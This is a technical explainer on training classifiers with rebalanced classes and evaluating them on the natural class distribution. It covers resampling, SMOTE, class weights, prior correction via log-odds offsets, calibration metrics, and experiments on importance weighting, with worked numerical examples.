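# Training on rebalanced classes and evaluating on the original distribution: effects on loss, calibration and reported metrics

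## Rare classes, rebalanced training data and the worked example

A binary classifier sorts cases into a positive class, which is usually the one of interest (such as fraudulent payments or malignant tumours), and a negative class that holds everything else. Most classifiers first output a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the case is positive. A threshold then turns that number into a yes or a no. Class imbalance means that one class is much rarer than the other. The prevalence, or base rate, is the share of positives in a dataset or population, written π. The natural distribution is the class mix of the population where people will use the classifier.

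Class imbalance is common. In *SMOTE* (2002), Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues described ratios of about 100 to 1 as common in fraud detection and cited reports of up to 100,000 to 1 in other applications. A tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, uses a dataset with 492 frauds among 284,807 card transactions, a prevalence of 0.17%. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a review of machine-learning studies in surgery, counted 131 studies where the rarer outcome made up less than 20% of cases, including 77 where it made up less than 5%.

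Practitioners often respond by rebalancing, which means changing the class mix in training so that the rare class counts for about as much as the common one. They then use the model on data where the rare class is still rare. This mismatch affects the model's probabilities, its loss and some of its reported scores, while other scores barely change.

### Accuracy and the 99% model

The usual reason for rebalancing is that accuracy, the share of cases a model classifies correctly, can be high even when the model never detects the rare class. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that labels every patient as low risk. It identifies none of the patients who have the event, but its accuracy is 50% if half the patients have it and 99% if only 1% do. In the mammography data that Chawla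 and colleagues used, 260 of 11,183 samples are calcifications, so labelling every sample "no calcification" gives an accuracy of 97.68%. A decision tree on those data reached about 97%, slightly lower than that, according to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, a survey of the field by Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026).

Researchers disagree about whether imbalanced data need correcting. A common argument for correcting them is that a training procedure that minimises overall error can reach a low error while neglecting the minority class. van den Goorbergh and colleagues instead blame the use of accuracy as a measure and the habit of setting the threshold at 0.5. If the predicted probabilities are reliable, a doctor can set the treatment threshold at 0.1, accepting up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. The 99% example supports their view, because its arithmetic is the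 same however well a trained model could separate the classes. Imbalance is also seldom the only difficulty. Others that Intharah and colleagues list include overlap between the classes, noisy examples and a shortage of minority cases, and changing the class ratio does not by itself add new positives.

### Ways of rebalancing

Take a training set of 10,000 cases with 100 positives and 9,900 negatives.

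Undersampling discards majority-class cases at random. Here it would keep all 100 positives and discard 9,800 of the 9,900 negatives, leaving 200 cases. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues expected the method to need a larger original sample because it discards these cases.

Oversampling instead repeats minority-class cases, drawn at random with replacement, until the classes are the same size. The training set grows to 19,800 cases, in which each positive appears 99 times on average. Chawla and colleagues observed that decision trees trained on such copies form small, very specific regions around the repeated points, which is a form of overfitting.

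SMOTE, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique, picks a minority case, finds its nearest minority neighbours (five in the original version), chooses one of them and places a new case at a random position on the line between the two. In the original paper's example, the case is at (6, 4) and its neighbour is at (4, 3), so a random fraction of one half would put the synthetic case at (5, 3.5). For the training set above, SMOTE would add 9,800 synthetic positives to the 100 real ones.

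Class weights change how much each case contributes to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, without changing the data. In the Python library scikit-learn, the "balanced" setting of *sklearn.utils.class_weight.compute_class_weight* gives each case a weight equal to the total number of cases divided by the product of the number of classes and the number of cases in its class. Each positive gets a weight of 10,000 / (2 × 100) = 50 and each negative 10,000 / (2 × 9,900) ≈ 0.505, so both classes have a total weight of 5,000.

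Google's *Class-imbalanced datasets*, a lesson for developers, recommends downsampling the majority class and then upweighting it, a hybrid that is easy to confuse with these methods. If a developer keeps one negative in 99 and gives each one kept a weight of 99, the training batches are balanced, but the total weight of the negatives is the same as before downsampling, so the loss still reflects a prevalence of 1%.

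Rebalancing usually aims for a 1:1 ratio, but it can stop short of that or go past it. In *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (2026), one use of SMOTE raised a minority class from under 1% to about 9.5% of the training data. Chawla and colleagues also used ratios past 1:1. Undersampling at 200%, in their terms, leaves twice as many minority cases as majority ones, so 50 positives and 200 negatives become 50 and 25.

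SMOTE is by far the best known of these methods. Intharah and colleagues counted 34,416 works citing the original paper by November 2026, about half of them from outside computer science. Many studies still apply no correction, including 75 of those with imbalanced outcomes in the surgical review.

### Training, validation and test sets

Developers normally divide their data into training, validation and test sets. The model fits its parameters to the training set. Developers use the validation set, which is held out from training, to make choices such as which settings to use, where to put the threshold, or which checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) to keep. They use the test set only to estimate how well the finished model performs. The three sets can have different class mixes, and in practice several combinations occur.

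| Training | Validation | Test | How it comes about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Natural | Natural | No rebalancing |
| Balanced | Natural | Natural | The developer splits the data first and rebalances only the training part |
| Balanced | Balanced | Natural | The developer sets the test set aside, rebalances the rest and then splits off a validation set |
| Balanced | Balanced | Balanced | The developer rebalances before splitting, or collects equal numbers of each class from the start |
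| Natural | Natural | Balanced | The developer wants both classes to count equally in the final score |

Studies of rebalancing typically train on balanced data and test on the original distribution. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), a study of clinical risk models, resampled its training data to 1:1 and left the test data unchanged. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues did the same with data on ovarian tumours. They split 3,369 patients into 2,695 for training and 674 for testing and rebalanced only the training set, so the test set kept its 140 malignancies, about 21%.

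Intharah and colleagues read 110 applications of SMOTE in full and found 41 that stated they had resampled only the training data. Another 46 had resampled the whole dataset before splitting it, so their reported results came from resampled test data. The remaining 23 did not say which they had done. Resampling before the split also causes leakage, where copies of a test case, or synthetic points built from it, can end up in the training set.

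Some test sets are balanced by design. A case-control study recruits similar numbers of people with and without a disease, however rare the disease is outside the study, so every split of its data is roughly balanced. *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* (Xia and Klusowski, 2026) also targets a balanced distribution deliberately, starting from imbalanced data and evaluating performance as if the classes were equally common. That is a legitimate aim, but the resulting score describes performance on a balanced population rather than the natural one.

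### Terms for probabilities and scores

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds, or logit, are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, 0.9 has about 2.20, 0.1 has about −2.20 and 0.01 has about −4.60. Logistic regression adds up evidence on this scale, and so do neural networks that end in a sigmoid, the function that turns log-odds back into a probability.

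Cross-entropy, or log loss, is the average negative log of the probability that the model gave to the true class. For a case with label y (1 if positive, 0 if negative) and predicted probability p, scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring* gives it as −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]. The loss for a positive case is 0.105 if the model gave it 0.9 and 2.303 if the model gave it 0.1. The Brier score is the average squared difference between p and y, which is 0.01 for the first of these cases and 0.81 for the second. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, class both measures as strictly proper, meaning that the expected score is best only when the predictions are the true probabilities. Cross-entropy is also the loss that training commonly minimises.

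Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, one in five cases given a predicted probability of 0.2 should turn out positive. Two measures of calibration come from fitting a logistic regression to the test data, with the log-odds of the model's predictions as the only input.

- The calibration intercept is the constant in that regression when the coefficient on the predicted log-odds stays fixed at 1. Its ideal value is 0, and a negative value means that the predictions are too high on average.
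- The calibration slope is the coefficient itself when the regression is free to estimate it. Its ideal value is 1. Below 1 the predictions are too extreme, and above 1 they are too timid.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts cases into bins by predicted probability, measures the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the share of positives, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. A bin of 200 cases with an average prediction of 0.3 and 40 positives has a gap of 0.1. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026), which defines ECE this way for two classes, warns that opposite errors within a bin can cancel out.

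A second widely used version compares the model's confidence in its predicted class with how often that prediction is correct; *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the formula. This version treats outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 as 90% confidence and puts them in the same bin, so errors on predicted positives can cancel errors on predicted negatives. The version based on the share of positives is safer for a rare class.

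Discrimination is a different property: how well the scores rank positives above negatives. Its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. AUROC is 0.5 for a model with no ability to rank and 1 for a perfect ranking.

The remaining measures need a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of positives that the model flags, and specificity is the share of negatives that it leaves unflagged. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

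Van Calster and colleagues calculate all of these for ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They used data on 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignancy. The model ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.91, but its calibration intercept was 0.81, which means its probabilities were too low on average. The calibration slope of 0.93 was close to ideal. At a threshold of 10%, the model flagged 578 women, 414 of whom had a malignancy, giving a precision of 72%, a recall of 95% and an F1 of 0.82.

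### The worked example

In the worked example, 1% of cases are positive, and a single yes-or-no signal appears in 90% of positives and 10% of negatives. The signal could be a medical test result or a fraud alert, because the calculation depends only on the percentages.

Suppose a developer undersamples until the training set has 100 positives and 100 negatives. The signal is present in 90 of the positives and 10 of the negatives, so 90 of the 100 cases with the signal are positive, as are 10 of the 100 cases without it. A model that fits these data well outputs 0.9 when the signal is present and 0.1 when it is absent.

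Oversampling gives the same two numbers, because 9,900 copied positives would include about 8,910 with the signal, against 990 negatives with it. Class weights also give them, because 90 positives at a weight of 50 total 4,500, and 990 negatives at a weight of 0.505 total 500. SMOTE does not fit the example, since a yes-or-no signal has no values in between, and van den Goorbergh and colleagues note that the method is meant for continuous variables.

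Rebalancing changes only the shares of the two classes, not how often the signal appears within each class. Statisticians call this prior shift, or label shift.

Now the developer applies the model to 10,000 new cases from the natural distribution.

| | Signal present, output 0.9 | Signal absent, output 0.1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Negative | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
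| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the model flags every case that has the signal. This gives 90 true positives, 10 false negatives, 990 false positives and 8,910 true negatives.

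## Why balanced training raises the predicted probability of the rare class

In the worked example, the model trained on balanced data outputs 0.9 when the signal is present. In the natural distribution, only 90 of the 1,080 cases with the signal are positive, or 8.3%. The model learned from a population in which half the cases are positive, and 0.9 is the correct probability for that population, so the gap is not a fitting error.

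### What minimising cross-entropy produces

Take all the training cases that share one input, such as all those with the signal, and let q be the share of them that are positive. If the model gives each of these cases the probability p, their average cross-entropy is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

The derivative of the expected loss with respect to p is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)). It is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the loss is lowest at p = q. A model that can output a different probability for every input therefore has the lowest expected loss when each output equals the class probability for that input in the training distribution.

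In the balanced training set, q is 0.9 for cases with the signal. For these cases, an output of 0.9 gives an average loss of 0.325, while an output of 0.083, which would be correct in the natural distribution, gives 2.245. Training on these data therefore moves the model's output away from the natural probability and toward 0.9.

The result also covers neural networks with many classes, as *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) notes. Logistic regression is less flexible because its log-odds must be a weighted sum of the inputs. *Local case-control sampling* (Fithian and Hastie, 2013) explains that, with enough data, its coefficients converge to those that minimize expected loss in the sampled population. The fitted model therefore recovers the true log-odds if they have this form. Otherwise, it converges to the best available approximation, and the offset derived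 below may no longer hold.

### The offset from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds. For a case with input x,

P(positive | x) / P(negative | x) = π/(1 − π) × P(x | positive) / P(x | negative).

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, which depend only on prevalence. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how common the input is among positives divided by how common it is among negatives. Random rebalancing changes the prior odds but not the likelihood ratio.

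For a case with the signal, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9. The prior odds of being positive are 1 in the balanced data and 1/99 in the natural distribution. Multiplying these by the likelihood ratio gives odds of 9 in the balanced data (a probability of 0.9) and 9/99 = 1/11 in the natural distribution (a probability of 0.083). For a case without the signal, the likelihood ratio is 1/9, and the probability of being positive is 0.1 in the balanced data and 0.0011 in the natural distribution.

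Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The prior log-odds of balanced data are ln 1 = 0, so

natural log-odds = balanced log-odds + ln(π/(1 − π)).

At a prevalence of 1%, the added term is −4.595. A case with the signal has balanced log-odds of 2.197, so its log-odds at this prevalence are 2.197 − 4.595 = −2.398, which is a probability of 0.083.

Training data need not be exactly balanced. If the prevalence is π₁ in training and π₂ in the population where the model will be used, then

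log-odds at π₂ = log-odds at π₁ + ln(π₂/(1 − π₂)) − ln(π₁/(1 − π₁)).

Suppose the developer keeps four negatives for each positive, so the training prevalence is 20%. The model then outputs 0.69 when the signal is present, and the offset to the natural distribution is −4.595 + 1.386 = −3.209. The corrected probability is again 0.083. In *The Law of Total Odds*, Tasche (2013) expresses the same relation as a ratio: the odds for a case divided by the prior odds are equal in both populations.

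The next table starts from a model trained on balanced data and gives the correct probability at four natural prevalences.

| Natural prevalence | Offset | Output 0.9 becomes | Output 0.5 becomes | Output 0.1 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.847 | 0.794 | 0.3 | 0.045 |
| 10% | −2.197 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.012 |
| 1% | −4.595 | 0.083 | 0.01 | 0.0011 |
| 0.1% | −6.907 | 0.0089 | 0.001 | 0.00011 |

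An output of 0.5 from a model trained on balanced classes means that the input is equally common in both classes. Such an input carries no information about the class, so the correct probability under the original distribution is the prevalence of the rare class.

The offset is the same for every case on the log-odds scale, but its effect on the probability varies. At 1% prevalence, an output of 0.9 is about 11 times too high and an output of 0.1 is about 89 times too high, though the first error is much larger in absolute terms. Fithian and Hastie give a fictitious example of a rare disease with four risk groups, where sampling equal numbers of sick and healthy people adds about 3.8 to the log-odds in every group. A true risk of 37% becomes a predicted risk of 94%, 2% becomes 46%, and 0.005% becomes only 0.2%.

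The average prediction also rises. Over the 10,000 natural cases in the worked example, the balanced model outputs 0.9 for 1,080 cases and 0.1 for 8,920, an average of 18.6% where the true prevalence is 1%. Tasche proves that such an excess is at most the gap between the training and natural prevalences, here 49 percentage points, and at least that gap multiplied by the overlap between the classes. The overlap is the sum over inputs of the smaller of the two within-class shares. Here it is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the minimum excess is 9.8 points, and the actual excess is 17.6. Inputs that separate the classes better have a smaller overlap and tend to leave a smaller excess. Intharah and colleagues report in their survey that experiments with logistic regression find error in the same direction.

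### Elkan's Theorem 2 and its assumption

A widely cited statement of the conversion is Theorem 2 of Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Let p be the correct probability for a case from a population with base rate b. If the case instead comes from a population with base rate b′, its correct probability is

p′ = b′(p − pb) / (b − pb + b′p − bb′).

With p = 0.9, b = 0.5 and b′ = 0.01, the numerator is 0.0045 and the denominator is 0.054, which gives 0.083 again. The formula is the log-odds relation rewritten in terms of probabilities.

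Elkan's proof applies Bayes' rule using the ratio of how common the input is in the negative class to how common it is in the positive class. The new probability depends on these two frequencies only through their ratio, which can be calculated from p and b even though the frequencies themselves cannot. In the example, the ratio is (0.1/0.9) × (0.5/0.5) = 1/9. With the new base rate of 0.01, the new probability is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99/9) = 0.083.

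The theorem assumes prior shift, meaning that inputs within each class have the same distribution in both populations. Random undersampling and copying random positives both satisfy this assumption on average. Elkan cautions that deleting or duplicating examples non-randomly can introduce bias if the choice is correlated with some property of the examples. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) points out that SMOTE also breaks the assumption, because its synthetic points change the distribution of inputs within the minority class.

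Data collection can also introduce differences between the classes that adjusting for prevalence can't remove. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, describe a study that compares every liver-cancer patient from a local hospital with a random sample of Americans without the disease. Besides having cancer, the patients differ from the comparison group in having sought care, found the right specialist and taken the right tests. King and Zeng suggest drawing the comparison group from people who took the same test and turned out not to have the disease, although the results would then apply only to the kind of people who take the test.

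Elkan assumes that the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Tasche shows that the conversion needs slightly less, because this distribution may change as long as the likelihood ratio for each input does not. Random resampling meets both conditions, so the difference matters mainly when the natural population has changed since the developer collected the data.

Elkan stresses that the theorem concerns true probabilities and does not depend on how a model estimates them. If a model's outputs are wrong for the balanced population, the formula converts them into wrong outputs for the natural one. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) makes the same point about neural networks, for which the adjustment is unbiased only when the original model matches the class probabilities of its training distribution.

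The effect is unusually direct in a naive Bayes classifier, which estimates the distribution of inputs separately for each class and then combines these estimates with the class shares using Bayes' rule. Changing the class mix in training therefore changes only the estimated base rate. Elkan concludes that there is little reason to expect such a classifier to make better decisions at one training base rate than at another.

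### Why class weights have the same effect

Let w₁ be the class weight on positives and w₀ the class weight on negatives, and let q now be the share of positives among natural cases with a given input. The average weighted loss for these cases is

−w₁ q ln p − w₀ (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

and it is lowest when

p/(1 − p) = (w₁/w₀) × q/(1 − q).

Weighting multiplies the odds by w₁/w₀, which adds ln(w₁/w₀) to the log-odds. With the "balanced" weights of 50 and 0.505, the ratio is 99, so weighting adds ln 99 = 4.595, which cancels the offset of −4.595.

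Fithian and Hastie derive the corresponding result for sampling. If each positive enters the training set with probability a₁ and each negative with probability a₀, the log-odds in the sample exceed those in the population by ln(a₁/a₀). In the worked example, a₁/a₀ is again 99 for both undersampling and oversampling. Elkan treats weighting and resampling as two ways to make the same change in the class mix, and suggests weighting when the learning algorithm accepts weights.

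The equivalence holds at the optimum for a flexible model with unlimited data. With finite data, undersampling leaves 200 cases instead of 10,000, so the estimates are noisier. They may lose less precision than one would expect from this reduction, because the number of rare cases typically determines most of the statistical noise in very imbalanced data, as Fithian and Hastie note. *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) observes that weights can also have little effect on a model that separates its training classes perfectly, since a solution with zero loss still has zero loss after weighting.

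### Logistic regression and case-control studies

Logistic regression computes the log-odds as a constant, called the intercept, plus the sum of each input multiplied by its own coefficient. Adding the same number to the log-odds of every case is therefore equivalent to adding it to the intercept. If the model has the right form, the coefficients don't need to change.

In the worked example, the input is 1 when the signal is present and 0 when it is absent. Separate fits to the balanced and natural data give the following values.

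| | Intercept | Coefficient on the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced data | −2.197 | 4.394 |
| Natural data | −6.792 | 4.394 |

Balancing the classes multiplies the odds of being positive by 99, both with the signal and without it. This raises the intercept by 4.595, the logarithm of 99. The coefficient stays the same because it is the logarithm of the odds ratio, 81, which is the odds with the signal divided by the odds without it, so the factor of 99 cancels.

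Epidemiologists worked this out for case-control studies, which select people by disease status and look back at their past exposures. Logistic regression models disease given exposure, so it was not obvious that it would be valid for data collected in the reverse order. Breslow, Robins and Wellner (2000), in *On the Semi-Parametric Efficiency of Logistic Regression under Case-Control Sampling*, credit J. A. Anderson with showing in 1972 that it is valid when the inputs are discrete. Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*, removed that restriction. They showed that researchers can analyse the data as if they had followed people forward in time and still get correct odds ratios, with correct large-sample variances.

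The exception is the intercept. The population intercept cannot be estimated from case-control data alone, because diseases with quite different prevalences can produce the same data. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, gives the fitted intercept as the population intercept plus ln(p₁/p₀), where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities that a diseased and a healthy person enter the sample. A researcher who knows both probabilities can subtract this term to recover the population intercept.

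The textbook adds that the logistic model is the only one of its kind with this property. Probit regression, for example, replaces the sigmoid with the cumulative normal curve. Bayes' rule still gives the correct change in its probabilities, but the changed curve no longer has the probit form, so fitting a probit model to rebalanced data generally changes its coefficients as well as its intercept.

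King and Zeng brought the method to political science, where the rare events included wars. In their dataset of pairs of countries in each year since the Second World War, only 1,042 of the 303,814 observations were pairs at war. Collecting every war and a small random sample of peaceful pairs could save as much as 99% of the variable costs of data collection. Negatives add less and less information once they outnumber the positives, so King and Zeng advised that researchers would rarely want more than about two to five times as many negatives as positives.

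They then described two ways to recover the population probabilities. Prior correction fits an ordinary logistic regression and subtracts

ln[((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ))]

from the intercept, where τ is the share of positives in the population and ȳ is their share in the sample. For the worked example this is ln 99, and −2.197 − 4.595 gives the natural intercept of −6.792. The same subtraction works for a neural network with a sigmoid output, where it applies to the constant in the final layer. King and Zeng did not claim to have invented prior correction. They reported that epidemiologists usually attribute it to Prentice and Pyke, while economists cite a 1977 paper by Charles Manski and Steven Lerman, who in turn credited an unpublished comment by Daniel McFadden.

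The alternative is to weight each positive by τ/ȳ and each negative by (1 − τ)/(1 − ȳ) during the fit. In the example these weights are 0.02 and 1.98, so each negative counts 99 times as much as each positive, which cancels the effect of balancing. King and Zeng preferred prior correction when the researcher is confident about the form of the model, and weighting otherwise.

The paper also introduces a "rare events" correction, which is easy to confuse with prior correction. It addresses a small-sample bias in logistic regression, which tends to give the rare class too low a probability even on natural data, whereas balancing raises that probability. For a simple model with one input whose coefficient is fixed at 1, King and Zeng approximate the bias in the intercept as (π − 0.5)/(nπ(1 − π)), where n is the number of cases and π is the prevalence. With 10,000 cases and a prevalence of 1%,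 the bias is about −0.005. Balancing the classes raises the intercept by 4.595, roughly 900 times as much, so this bias is a poor reason for balancing a dataset of that size.

### Why ranking does not change

Adding the same number to every log-odds value preserves the order of the values, and so does converting them to probabilities with the sigmoid. AUROC depends only on this order, so the adjustment does not change it. In the worked example, AUROC is 0.90 whether the two outputs are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.083 and 0.0011, if ties between a positive and a negative count as half.

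Pozzolo et al. also concluded that undersampling preserves the ranking of the true probabilities but harms calibration. The offset from balancing therefore cannot improve ranking. If a model trained on balanced data ranks cases better or worse than one trained on natural data, the difference must have another cause, such as the smaller sample or a model too simple to fit both distributions.

### More than two classes

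A classifier with several classes usually computes one logit per class. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the sum. Hong, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling Label Distribution for Long-tailed Visual Recognition*, prove the general version of the conversion. To move from the training class mix to another, add to each class's logit

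ln(class share in the new population) − ln(class share in training).

Suppose a two-class model is trained on balanced data, but the positive class has a natural prevalence of 1%. Adjusting the model to that prevalence changes the positive logit by ln(0.01/0.5) = −3.912 and the negative logit by ln(0.99/0.5) = 0.683. The difference, −4.595, is the binary offset.

Suppose three classes make up 90%, 9% and 1% of the natural population, and a model is trained on equal numbers of each. For some case it outputs 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so the rarest class looks most likely. Multiplying these outputs by the natural shares gives 0.18, 0.018 and 0.006. Dividing by their sum, so that they add up to 1, gives 0.882, 0.088 and 0.029, and the most common class is now the most likely.

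Much of the research on problems with many classes applies the conversion in the other direction, from imbalanced training data to balanced test data. Hong and colleagues trained a network on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-100, a dataset of images in 100 classes, and found that the classes common in training received higher average predicted probabilities on a balanced test set. Menon and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the log of each class's training share from its logit. They note that the adjustment is old and cite King and Zeng among its earlier users. The case-control result also extends to several classes, since *Retrospective-prospective symmetry in the likelihood and Bayesian analysis of case-control studies* (2012) lists multinomial logistic regression, the version for several classes, among the models that share the property Prentice and Pyke established.

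With more than two classes, the conversion may not preserve how cases rank by their probability of belonging to a given class. The log-odds between any two classes still shift by the same amount for every case, but the log-odds of one class against all the others combined do not. With the same natural shares, suppose the balanced model's outputs, from the most common class to the rarest, are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 for case A and 0.1, 0.55 and 0.35 for case B. The conversion changes the probability of the rarest class from 0.4 to 0.9% for case A and from 0.35 to 2.4% for case B. The order reverses because in case A most of the remaining probability is on the most common class, which the conversion raises most.

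## When the shift is not a constant offset

The offset formula assumes that rebalancing leaves the distribution of inputs within each class unchanged and that the model matches the class probabilities in its training data. SMOTE violates the first assumption. A model can fail to match the class probabilities because it fits every training case exactly, or because undersampling has left it too few cases.

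If both assumptions held, undersampling, oversampling and class weights would all raise the log-odds by the same amount. Zewen Liu's experiments in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* gave very different results. On five public datasets, Liu tested a random forest, which averages many decision trees grown on random resamples of the data, and gradient boosting, which adds decision trees one at a time to reduce the remaining error. Liu balanced the training data to 1:1, left the test data unchanged and ran every combination with ten random seeds. The table gives the expected calibration error, averaged over both models.

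| Treatment of the training data | Mean of five datasets | Census data (3.2:1) | Yeast data (70:1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Random oversampling | 0.064 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| Random undersampling | 0.186 | 0.123 | 0.395 |

The means provide little information about rare classes, because positives make up 24% to 35% of cases in four of the five datasets. Only the yeast data, with 34 positives among 2,417 cases, are severely imbalanced. The formula gives an offset of ln 70.1 = 4.25 for these data. Undersampling raised the calibration error about fiftyfold, while weights and copies hardly changed it.

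### Why copies and weights can have little effect

Liu infers from the small effect of class weights that the harm comes from altering the data, not from rebalancing the loss. But random oversampling also alters the data, and at 70:1 its error was almost the same as with class weights. Class weights more likely had a small effect because these models fit their training data almost exactly.

Suppose the worked example has a second input, a measurement that is different for every case and unrelated to the class. A model gives each new case the label of the closest training case with the same signal value. With the natural training data, about 8.3% of new cases with the signal get a positive label, which matches the true share. Oversampling puts 99 copies of each positive in the same place, so no new case gets a different nearest neighbour and the share stays at 8.3%. Undersampling leaves 90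 positives and 10 negatives with the signal, and the share rises to about 90%. Both methods change the class mix by the same amount, but only undersampling changes this model's predictions, and there the change has its full effect.

Decision trees can behave similarly. A tree grown to purity keeps splitting until each leaf, or final group, contains only one class. A leaf with one positive case outputs 1 whether it holds one copy or 70, and whatever the case's weight, although copies and weights can change where the tree splits. Removing negatives has a larger effect because the leaves that contain positives then extend into the space the negatives had occupied, so more new cases fall into them.

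Liu's random forest used settings that grow trees to purity. Copying positives can still affect such a forest a little. Each tree is normally trained on about 63% of the original cases, but a positive with 70 copies appears in almost every tree's training sample. That can raise the forest's output near an isolated positive by a factor of about 1.6, which is small compared with a seventyfold change in the odds.

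The gradient boosting results also fit this explanation. Liu varied the number of boosting rounds to check whether the models had trained long enough. At 10 rounds, the mean calibration error was 0.061 without SMOTE and 0.133 with it. At 500 rounds, it was 0.125 without SMOTE and 0.121 with it. The effect of balancing disappeared as the model fit its training data more closely, although its calibration became poor for other reasons.

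Oversampling has its full effect when a model can't separate positives from negatives, as in the original worked example, where both have exactly the same inputs. Logistic regression with few inputs usually can't separate them either, and van den Goorbergh and colleagues found that oversampling made its risk estimates much too high.

Researchers have long compared oversampling and undersampling for decision trees. In *C4.5, Class Imbalance, and Cost Sensitivity*, Drummond and Holte compared the two for C4.5, a widely used tree algorithm, and argued for undersampling as the baseline.

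### Importance weighting in neural networks

Importance weighting multiplies each training case's loss by a chosen factor, and class weights are one form of it. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested it on networks large enough to fit all their training data. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, that number was no longer clearly related to the weights.

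Byrd and Lipton also removed some of one class's training images and weighted the loss to compensate. The removal changed the share of test images that the network assigned to each class, and the weights did not reverse that change. This matches the contrast between undersampling and weighting in Liu's forests. Byrd and Lipton's experiments support the mechanism but do not show how far the probabilities moved, because they counted predicted labels and did not measure calibration.

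The reason lies in the shape of cross-entropy. Let m be the log-odds that the model gives to a case's true class. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), which is close to e^(−m) when m is large. Multiplying it by a weight w gives

w e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w)).

A weight of 99 therefore has the same effect as subtracting ln 99 = 4.595 from m, which is the offset from the worked example. If the network can separate the classes, it can keep lowering its loss by increasing m. Subtracting 4.595 makes a large difference when m is about 5 but very little when m is 500.

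A linear model trained on separable data converges to the maximum-margin boundary, which leaves the widest possible gap between the classes, and importance weights do not change that boundary. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, point out that a whole-number weight is equivalent to repeating a case that many times, and repeated points do not move the boundary. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, had already proved the general result for linear models and, under further assumptions, for neural networks.

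Wang and colleagues blame the exponential tail of cross-entropy and propose a loss that falls more slowly for large m, so that the final boundary depends on the weights. In their experiments, this loss improved test accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy. Their theory assumes a balanced test population, so the gain does not imply better predicted probabilities when the rare class is also rare in the test data.

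Weights can still matter in practice because developers often stop training long before the effect disappears. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, it took more than 100 epochs to fade in BERT, a language model that developers typically fine-tune for three or four. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied the early phase using four handwritten digits, two with 100 training images each and two with 10 each. With the ordinary loss, the network separated the two common digits by step 40 but did not separate the two rare ones until step 183. With the weighted loss, it had improved on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, weighting changes the order in which the network learns the classes but not the solution it eventually reaches.

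Regularisation, which discourages overfitting, can preserve some of the effect of weighting. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which keeps a network's parameters small, restored part of it. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that the effect faded, but an L2 penalty did not restore it when the classes were imbalanced. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites evidence that larger models respond less to weights. It looks for the best weights when a developer retrains only the last layer and has more examples than parameters.

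The class weights alone therefore do not determine the right offset for prior correction. If a network's log-odds have shifted by less than ln(w₁/w₀), subtracting the full amount makes its predictions too low.

### How SMOTE changes the minority class

SMOTE places synthetic cases between real ones, which makes the minority class less spread out. Intharah and colleagues describe earlier work showing that, with many inputs, SMOTE preserves the average of each input but reduces its variability. With many inputs, a case's nearest neighbours may be almost as far away as any other minority case. If the two real cases SMOTE interpolates between are effectively independent, a random point between them has two-thirds of the original variance on each input.

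Suppose that one input has a mean of 0 among negatives and 2 among positives, with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes. In balanced data, the correct log-odds at a value x are 2x − 2. If the synthetic positives are roughly normal with two-thirds of the variance, a flexible model trained on them has an additional error of about

0.20 − 0.25(x − 2)².

No single offset can correct the log-odds at all three points, because they are too high by 0.20 at x = 2 and too low by 0.80 at x = 0 and x = 4.

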